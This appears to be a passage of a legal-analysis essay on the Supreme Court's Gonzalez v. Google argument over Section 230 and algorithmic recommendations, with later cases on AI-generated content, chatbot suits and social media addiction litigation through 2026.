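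Schnapper answered that the statute doesn't mention neutrality, and Kagan agreed. Thomas then pressed him on aiding and abetting. Schnapper had argued that a person who gives out the phone number of al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, helps the group even without urging anyone to join. Thomas asked about a directory service that gave a caller the number. Schnapper conceded that this probably wouldn't be enough for aiding and abetting, but said that officials and the media had warned YouTube and other companies dozens of times. Thomas objected that the complaint had moved "from recommendation to inaction".

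Kagan asked Blatt about the opposite case, an algorithm designed to show people ISIS videos they had not asked for and had no interest in. Blatt said Section 230 would protect it unless the company colluded with ISIS in a way that amounted to material support for terrorism, a federal crime. Kagan changed the example to an algorithm that looks for defamatory posts and puts them at the top. She asked whether the protection applied "regardless", and Blatt said, "Correct."

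Kagan's difficulty was that this platform would be answering for its own decision to send someone else's remark to millions of people who would never otherwise have seen it, rather than for the remark itself. Blatt compared that decision to a television channel's choice to rerun its most violent programs for a new audience, which might be bad but was still publishing. Her exception for collusion was also narrower than it sounded, because the Ninth Circuit had held that the carve-out for criminal law covers only prosecutions. The carve-out would therefore not by itself let a victim's family sue.

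Stewart agreed with Blatt that neutrality was irrelevant to immunity but thought it was "a big part" of liability under the Anti-Terrorism Act. A company that shows ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS, just as it shows cat videos to people interested in cats, is much less likely to be aiding terrorists than one that gives ISIS special treatment. If a platform moved ISIS videos to the top of people's queues to win support for the group, and a plaintiff could connect this to a particular attack, Stewart would let the suit proceed. Thomas's point seems to fit best with the question of liability. The pilaf example is a good reason to doubt that YouTube meant to help ISIS, but it doesn't show whether YouTube was acting as a publisher.

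Schnapper returned to neutrality in his rebuttal with a hypothetical example. An algorithm might detect that graduates of Spelman and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, tend to live in Prince George's County, Maryland. It might then show Black users videos about living there and white users videos about neighboring Montgomery County, though nobody had programmed it to steer people by race. Schnapper said a company could not keep calling the algorithm neutral once it knew what was happening. Blatt had said that Section 230 doesn't protect treatment based on status but does allow matching on other criteria. The example was awkward for her because matching on other criteria would have led the algorithm to treat users differently by race.

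### Gorsuch's question about AI

Gorsuch addressed neutrality through the statute's definitions, starting with the picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting listed in (f)(4). He said a court might regard these activities as creating content in a First Amendment case, but Section 230 treats them as something different and protects them. Under (f)(3), a company becomes a content provider and loses protection only when it goes beyond these activities.

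He then turned to the Ninth Circuit's test. A program can follow neutral rules and still write something new, he said, because artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today". Such output would go beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and so would not be protected. "Let's assume that's right," he told Schnapper, and asked what that would mean for YouTube. The Court could say that "Up next" was YouTube's own content, or that it was more like picking and choosing. Or it could hold that the Ninth Circuit had overlooked the possibility that a neutral tool could create content, and send the case back for reconsideration.

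Gorsuch's remark was an assumption in a question about a video site, and no party had asked the Court to rule on AI-written text. Later accounts have sometimes omitted that it was an assumption. For instance, GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reported that Gorsuch had suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots. He did suggest this, but he did so to test the word "neutral".

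Schnapper said this wasn't the family's theory but that there was nothing wrong with it. He had just rejected Gorsuch's first premise because he thought (f)(4) didn't apply to YouTube, but he liked the conclusion. He said software could assemble a catalogue of ISIS videos, and the catalogue would be a new work, just as copyright law treats a compilation as distinct from the items in it.

Stewart had two chances to respond to Gorsuch but did not discuss poetry or polemics in either answer. Thomas first asked him about Gorsuch's hypothetical, describing it as AI making "content organizational decisions". Stewart answered that if AI chose which video went into a person's queue, the choice would still be YouTube's, which addressed AI that selects content but not AI that writes it. When Gorsuch later put his whole reading to him, Stewart disagreed with the first step. He said a company that sorts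 content remains an interactive computer service, but Section 230 doesn't excuse it if it sorts unlawfully.

Blatt told Gorsuch he was "absolutely correct" about the definitions, a reading that would protect most of what YouTube does. She agreed that a service could in principle be liable for its own content, but opposed sending the case back. Gorsuch gave three reasons to send it back: the word "neutral" isn't in the statute, algorithms can generate content just as people can, and he doubted that any algorithm designed to maximize profit is neutral. Blatt said he was making too much of a sentence or two in the Ninth Circuit's opinion that only described a weak complaint.

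The word in Gorsuch's list that is hardest to apply is "digest". A poem is plainly more than a digest of other people's content. But his reading gives no clear answer for an AI system's one-paragraph summary of ten news articles, because the summary digests the articles in the ordinary sense and also contains sentences that appear in none of them.

### AI output since the hearing

Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, reached the same conclusion as Gorsuch with a simpler argument. He told The Washington Post in 2023 that a provider claiming immunity "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content, according to Reason's *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*. That year, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the protection, but the bill did not become law.

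Chatbot companies have differed over whether to use Section 230 as a defense. Character.AI had tried several other defenses but not Section 230, according to an interview in Fortune (2025). OpenAI invoked it against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, as reported in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

Both sides have reasons to avoid the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that a company has little reason to risk a bad precedent because it can often win on other grounds, for example by showing that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact. Plaintiffs describe the chatbot as a defective product, as the mother of Sewell Setzer did after her son's suicide in 2024. Character.AI and Google responded that a chatbot's words are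 protected speech. Judge Conway was not persuaded at that stage, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported.

The rulings closest to Gorsuch's question came on 24 March 2026 from Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California. Both suits concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who fell for the scheme alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses the scammers had used in false endorsements alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. Citing *Dyroff*, Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the amplification claims, but he let *Bouck* go forward. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog,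 quotes both orders.

Meta could argue that the scammers had told its tool what to promote. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the text without them, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot company that blames its user's prompt. Together, the two orders drew the line roughly where Gorsuch had, between selecting content and writing it. But Seeborg relied on Ninth Circuit precedent and kept the neutral tools test that Gorsuch had criticized.

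As Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note, Seeborg had taken the allegations in *Bouck* as true and made no findings of fact. In June he dismissed the suit under a 1998 law that blocks certain securities claims brought under state law. The investors had overcome immunity by arguing that Meta helped write the advertisements. Meta successfully argued that, if it had, they were suing over its own false statements about a stock, which the law forbids.

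Whether Section 230 covers features that use generative AI to evaluate, transform or summarize content is still an open question, which *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called an "issue of first impression." According to Techdirt, a Munich court decided a similar question under German law after Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own content because it drew connections found in none of the linked sources. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but under Gorsuch's distinction, its reasoning would leave an inaccurate summary unprotected.

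Images may bring the issue to a ruling sooner. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). The original photographs did not come from xAI, so the suit could test how much of an image an AI company must create before it is responsible "in part" under (f)(3). Four people have also brought a proposed class action over similar images, and in mid-2026 xAI was still trying to move that case to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

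## Whether the Court or Congress should draw the line, and what happened next

Schnapper and Stewart both asked the Court to read Section 230 more narrowly than the appeals courts had. Several justices seemed less troubled by the narrower reading than by imposing it, because companies had relied on the broader one for a quarter century.

### The nine greatest experts

After Schnapper told Kagan that a search engine could be liable for how it ranks results, she said she could imagine a world in which he was right and none of this had protection. She said every other industry has to bear the costs of its conduct and asked, "Why is it that the tech industry gets a pass?" But she also said that the justices were a court and "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet", which got a laugh. She said she didn't have to accept all of Blatt's "the sky is falling" warnings to see a lot of uncertainty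 in Schnapper's position, partly because the lines were so hard to draw. Perhaps Congress should want a system in which Google lacks protection, she said, but she asked whether that was "something for Congress to do, not the Court".

In context, the remark is about which institution should decide, though quoted alone it sounds like an admission that the justices didn't understand the technology. Kagan had some sympathy for the complaint that technology companies get special treatment, and she discounted the predictions of disaster. But she was concerned that a court has no good way to find out how much damage a new rule would do.

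Schnapper conceded the uncertainty but thought the companies should have to ask Congress for help. He said Congress had protected a few specific things in 1996 and could not have protected every useful practice that companies might invent later. In his view, a company whose new practice falls outside the law should go back to Congress and say, "We need you to broaden the statute." Kagan's approach put the burden of asking on the people who wanted less protection. Congress passes few laws on subjects this divisive, so the side that has to ask for a change probably won't get it.

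Kavanaugh pressed the economic point harder. He told Schnapper that the appeals courts had unanimously read a broad text to cover this sort of situation. Briefs on Google's side warned that retreating from that reading would "really crash the digital economy", with effects on workers, consumers and retirement plans. Kavanaugh said Congress could take such effects into account and the Court was not equipped to. Schnapper answered that the supposed consensus on recommendations rested on only three decisions, *Force*, *Dyroff* and this one. Kavanaugh was right about the outcomes of those cases, but two judges had dissented and Berzon had joined the Ninth Circuit's opinion reluctantly.

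Kavanaugh put the same concern to Stewart, saying the government was asking for "a very precise predictive judgment" that the consequences would not be too bad. Stewart granted that the Court could give weight to stability if the text were closely balanced and the existing rulings were basically uniform, but he thought neither was true.

Stewart had said that Congress could amend the law if new technology made a broader one desirable. Roberts pointed out that, according to the briefs, the internet would be "sunk" before Congress acted. Stewart replied that most of those predictions were based on a misunderstanding of the government's position, which was that YouTube should answer only for its own choices, not for the content of any video it recommended.

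Alito asked Blatt whether Google, and the internet with it, would collapse if the company could be liable for refusing to take down videos it knew to be defamatory and false. "I don't think Google would," she said, but she thought probably every other website might, because none was as big. In the transcript published by Hendrix, she then contrasted this with Europe, where websites do face such liability but, she said, without class actions or American plaintiffs' lawyers. She cited Yelp, which had spent heavily defending itself against businesses unhappy with their reviews.

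Blatt's concession was broader than it first appears, because Alito was asking about liability for knowingly leaving a video up, not just for recommending it. Even the government thought Section 230 barred that liability. If Google could survive that, it could presumably survive the government's narrower proposal. But her point about smaller websites still stood, and nobody at the hearing had figures to test it.

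### Barrett's way out

Schnapper was also representing the family in *Twitter v. Taamneh* the next day, and he acknowledged that the complaints in the two cases were much the same. Barrett asked whether the Court would have to decide the Section 230 question in *Gonzalez* at all if he lost *Taamneh*. Schnapper said the Gonzalez family should then have a chance to amend their complaint to meet whatever standard the Court set.

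She later asked Stewart whether the Court should "just send this back". He said the justices had presumably taken both cases because they thought it would help to clarify both laws. But if the *Twitter* ruling meant that Section 230 would no longer affect the outcome, he said, they could set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and return the case for reconsideration.

The Court ruled on 18 May 2023 in an unsigned opinion of barely three pages. The family had not challenged the Ninth Circuit's rejection of their claims about advertising money, so those holdings stood. Their remaining claims relied on allegations that they had conceded were "materially identical" to those in *Taamneh*, which the Court had just held failed. For that concession, the Court cited page 58 of the argument transcript, which also contains Schnapper's request to amend. His answers to Barrett were therefore part of the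 Court's reason for not deciding the question he had brought.

The Court said that "much (if not all)" of the Gonzalez family's complaint seemed to fail, but it declined to decide whether they could amend it and left the rest to the Ninth Circuit. It set aside the judgment, as the government had wanted, without endorsing Stewart's reading of Section 230. The order also left *Dyroff* in place, so Judge Seeborg could still rely on it in 2026.

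Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting protection for recommendations, welcomed the result as a reminder that plaintiffs need a plausible legal claim even without Section 230. The ruling also returned the matter to Congress, where Courthouse News reported that both parties disliked the law but could not agree on how to change it.

### Recommendations as infrastructure

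The reasoning that decided both cases is in *Taamneh*, where Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court. He held that aiding and abetting under JASTA requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. To be liable, the companies had to have knowingly given substantial help to the Istanbul nightclub attack itself, or have helped ISIS so pervasively that they shared responsibility for everything it did.

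According to the official summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) on Justia, the family had alleged that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities, but not that the companies gave the group special treatment or encouragement, or that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court compared running a social media platform to running an email or telephone service, whose owner is not an accomplice to every crime that customers use the service to arrange.

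Recommendations did not change this. Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted by MTSU's *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that the algorithms were "merely part of that infrastructure" and appeared indifferent to the content. The opinion adopts the view Thomas had put to Schnapper at the *Gonzalez* hearing, treating the allegations as mostly about a failure to act, which would require a strong showing of both help and intent.

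The ruling left the Section 230 question open. A court could accept that running a neutral algorithm doesn't make a platform a terrorist's accomplice and still hold, as Stewart had argued, that the platform's choice of videos is its own conduct. The Court also relied on how the parties had described the algorithms, so a plaintiff with evidence that a platform had favored a terrorist group would have a different case.

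### A world of lawsuits

During the argument, Kagan warned Stewart that he was "creating a world of lawsuits". Stewart doubted there would be many and expected judges to dismiss most early, because hardly any laws govern how websites order their content. Roberts thought terrorism claims would be a tiny part of the claims that followed, and listed defamation, discrimination, emotional distress and antitrust as others.

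Jackson asked Blatt whether she knew of any state where a company would be liable in defamation for organizing content. Blatt said no, but added that defamation wasn't her concern. She expected negligence and product liability claims over "design choices", including a parent's claim that something the site featured had made a child "addicted to whatever it was".

All of them were describing what would happen if the Court narrowed Section 230, which it never did. The lawsuits came anyway, and they look most like the ones Blatt described. Plaintiffs who sue over an addictive design claim that the platform is a defective product. They don't need to show that any particular post was unlawful, and they can argue that they aren't suing over anybody's content.

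Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, so TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and not information from "another" provider. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit ruled for Meta in a suit by the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the killer, but the court held that arranging and distributing other people's posts is publishing.

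Roberts had asked whose information the selection is, and *Anderson* gives the answer he seemed to favor. But it discusses only briefly Gorsuch's distinction between expression under the First Amendment and content under Section 230. *M.P.* is closer to Blatt's position, and it came from the same court as the *Henderson* test, which she and Schnapper had both claimed supported their side.

Stewart's forecast was least accurate in Los Angeles, where a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google in 2026 for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. This argument applies Blatt's test for where the harm comes from to the kind of claim she had feared. WTOP's *Supreme Court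 rejects Meta's appeal in Vermont social media addiction case* (2026) listed New Mexico and California as states where platforms had lost addiction cases.

A company also benefits more from avoiding a trial in such a case than from winning one. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal in *California v. Meta*, part of a large group of federal addiction cases. The court held that Section 230 can provide a defense to liability but not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A trial judge may still dismiss a claim on Section 230 grounds at the outset, but if the judge declines, the company may have to go through a trial before an appeals court will consider the point. That gives some support to Blatt's complaint about "death by a thousand cuts".

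### The Buffalo shooting

The closest later parallel to *Gonzalez* came from New York. In May 2022 a teenage gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a predominantly Black neighborhood of Buffalo. He had embraced the "Great Replacement Theory", a racist conspiracy theory that white people are being deliberately replaced. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued the major platforms. According to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), they alleged that the companies had radicalized him by recommending racist and violent content, and they brought product liability claims among others. Their allegation that the platforms' design had influenced the killer himself filled the largest gap in the Gonzalez complaint.

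Goldman reports in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that an intermediate appeals court dismissed the suits 3–2, holding that both Section 230 and the First Amendment barred them. In November 2026 the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, also ruled for the companies, 4–3, but its ruling for the largest platforms did not rely on Section 230.

The majority held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged proximate cause against Meta, Google and Reddit. Proximate cause requires an injury to be a natural and foreseeable result of what the defendant did, not just something that would not have happened without it. The majority reasoned that even if the platforms were defective and the defects had affected the gunman, his decision to commit mass murder was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law".

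Four other defendants, Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, did win under Section 230. The plaintiffs had argued that addictive features took the services outside the law's protection, but they hadn't identified any such features on these four. The majority therefore did not have to decide whether a properly described addictive feature would have removed that protection.

The 4–3 majority was more fragile than it looks. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the vote as 3–1–3. The majority opinion is unsigned and six paragraphs long, while Judge Rivera's opinion for the other side is long and full of citations. Goldman, a law professor, speculates that Rivera's was meant to be the majority opinion until Judge Caitlin Halligan changed sides.

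Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case, although the plaintiffs lost. She disagreed with the dissenters about foreseeability. The gunman had planned the attack painstakingly, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She thought liability would be very broad if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough to establish it.

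Her last reason depended on the content, because the plaintiffs themselves acknowledged that the racist material was a necessary link between the design and the deaths. Blatt had made almost the same point about ISIS videos in arguing for immunity, and Halligan used it to explain why the claim failed on causation. Immunity and causation are hard to separate when a recommendation does harm only through the content it recommends.

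Halligan left the scope of Section 230 more open than Blatt would have liked. New York's precedent, like *Zeran*, protects "traditional editorial functions", but she wrote that this did little to settle whether what modern platforms do counts as one.

The Buffalo ruling is good evidence for Stewart's forecast. A suit over recommendations failed before trial because the plaintiffs could not satisfy ordinary tort law, much as the Gonzalez family could not satisfy the Anti-Terrorism Act. But the ruling is weak evidence that addiction suits will fail, because the majority limited its conclusion to cases in which the platform's features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. A teenager who says that an app's design damaged her own mental health doesn't face the objection that somebody else's crime caused her injury, and Halligan had "little doubt" that such a plaintiff could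 allege a sufficient connection.

### Back to the Supreme Court

Meta has kept seeking Supreme Court review. In May 2026 the justices declined to hear its appeal in Vermont's addiction suit. WTOP reported that the appeal was about whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction over the company, so the refusal doesn't indicate the justices' views on Section 230.

The Nevada case raises the question directly. The state objects to notifications, endless scrolling, posts that disappear after a short time and videos that play automatically, which is the kind of feature Schnapper attacked in "Up next". It also alleges that Meta deceived the public about the risks. Nevada's Supreme Court let the claims proceed, according to Meta's (2026) request to the US Supreme Court for more time to appeal. Kagan granted the extension, according to the Court's docket in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Eighth Judicial District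 Court of Nevada* (2026).

In its August petition, Meta (2026) asked whether Section 230 bars claims over "editorial decisions about how to publish third-party content". Blatt made almost the same argument in 2023. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports that the company filed a second petition the same month, after the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a similar consumer protection suit.

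The Nevada petition also asks whether the First Amendment protects the same editorial decisions. Stewart had said at the hearing that a law dictating how a search engine ranks its results would raise First Amendment questions, not Section 230 ones. The answer would affect how much the Court could leave to Congress, as Kagan preferred. Congress can amend Section 230, but it could not pass an ordinary law to remove a protection that the Court had found in the Constitution.
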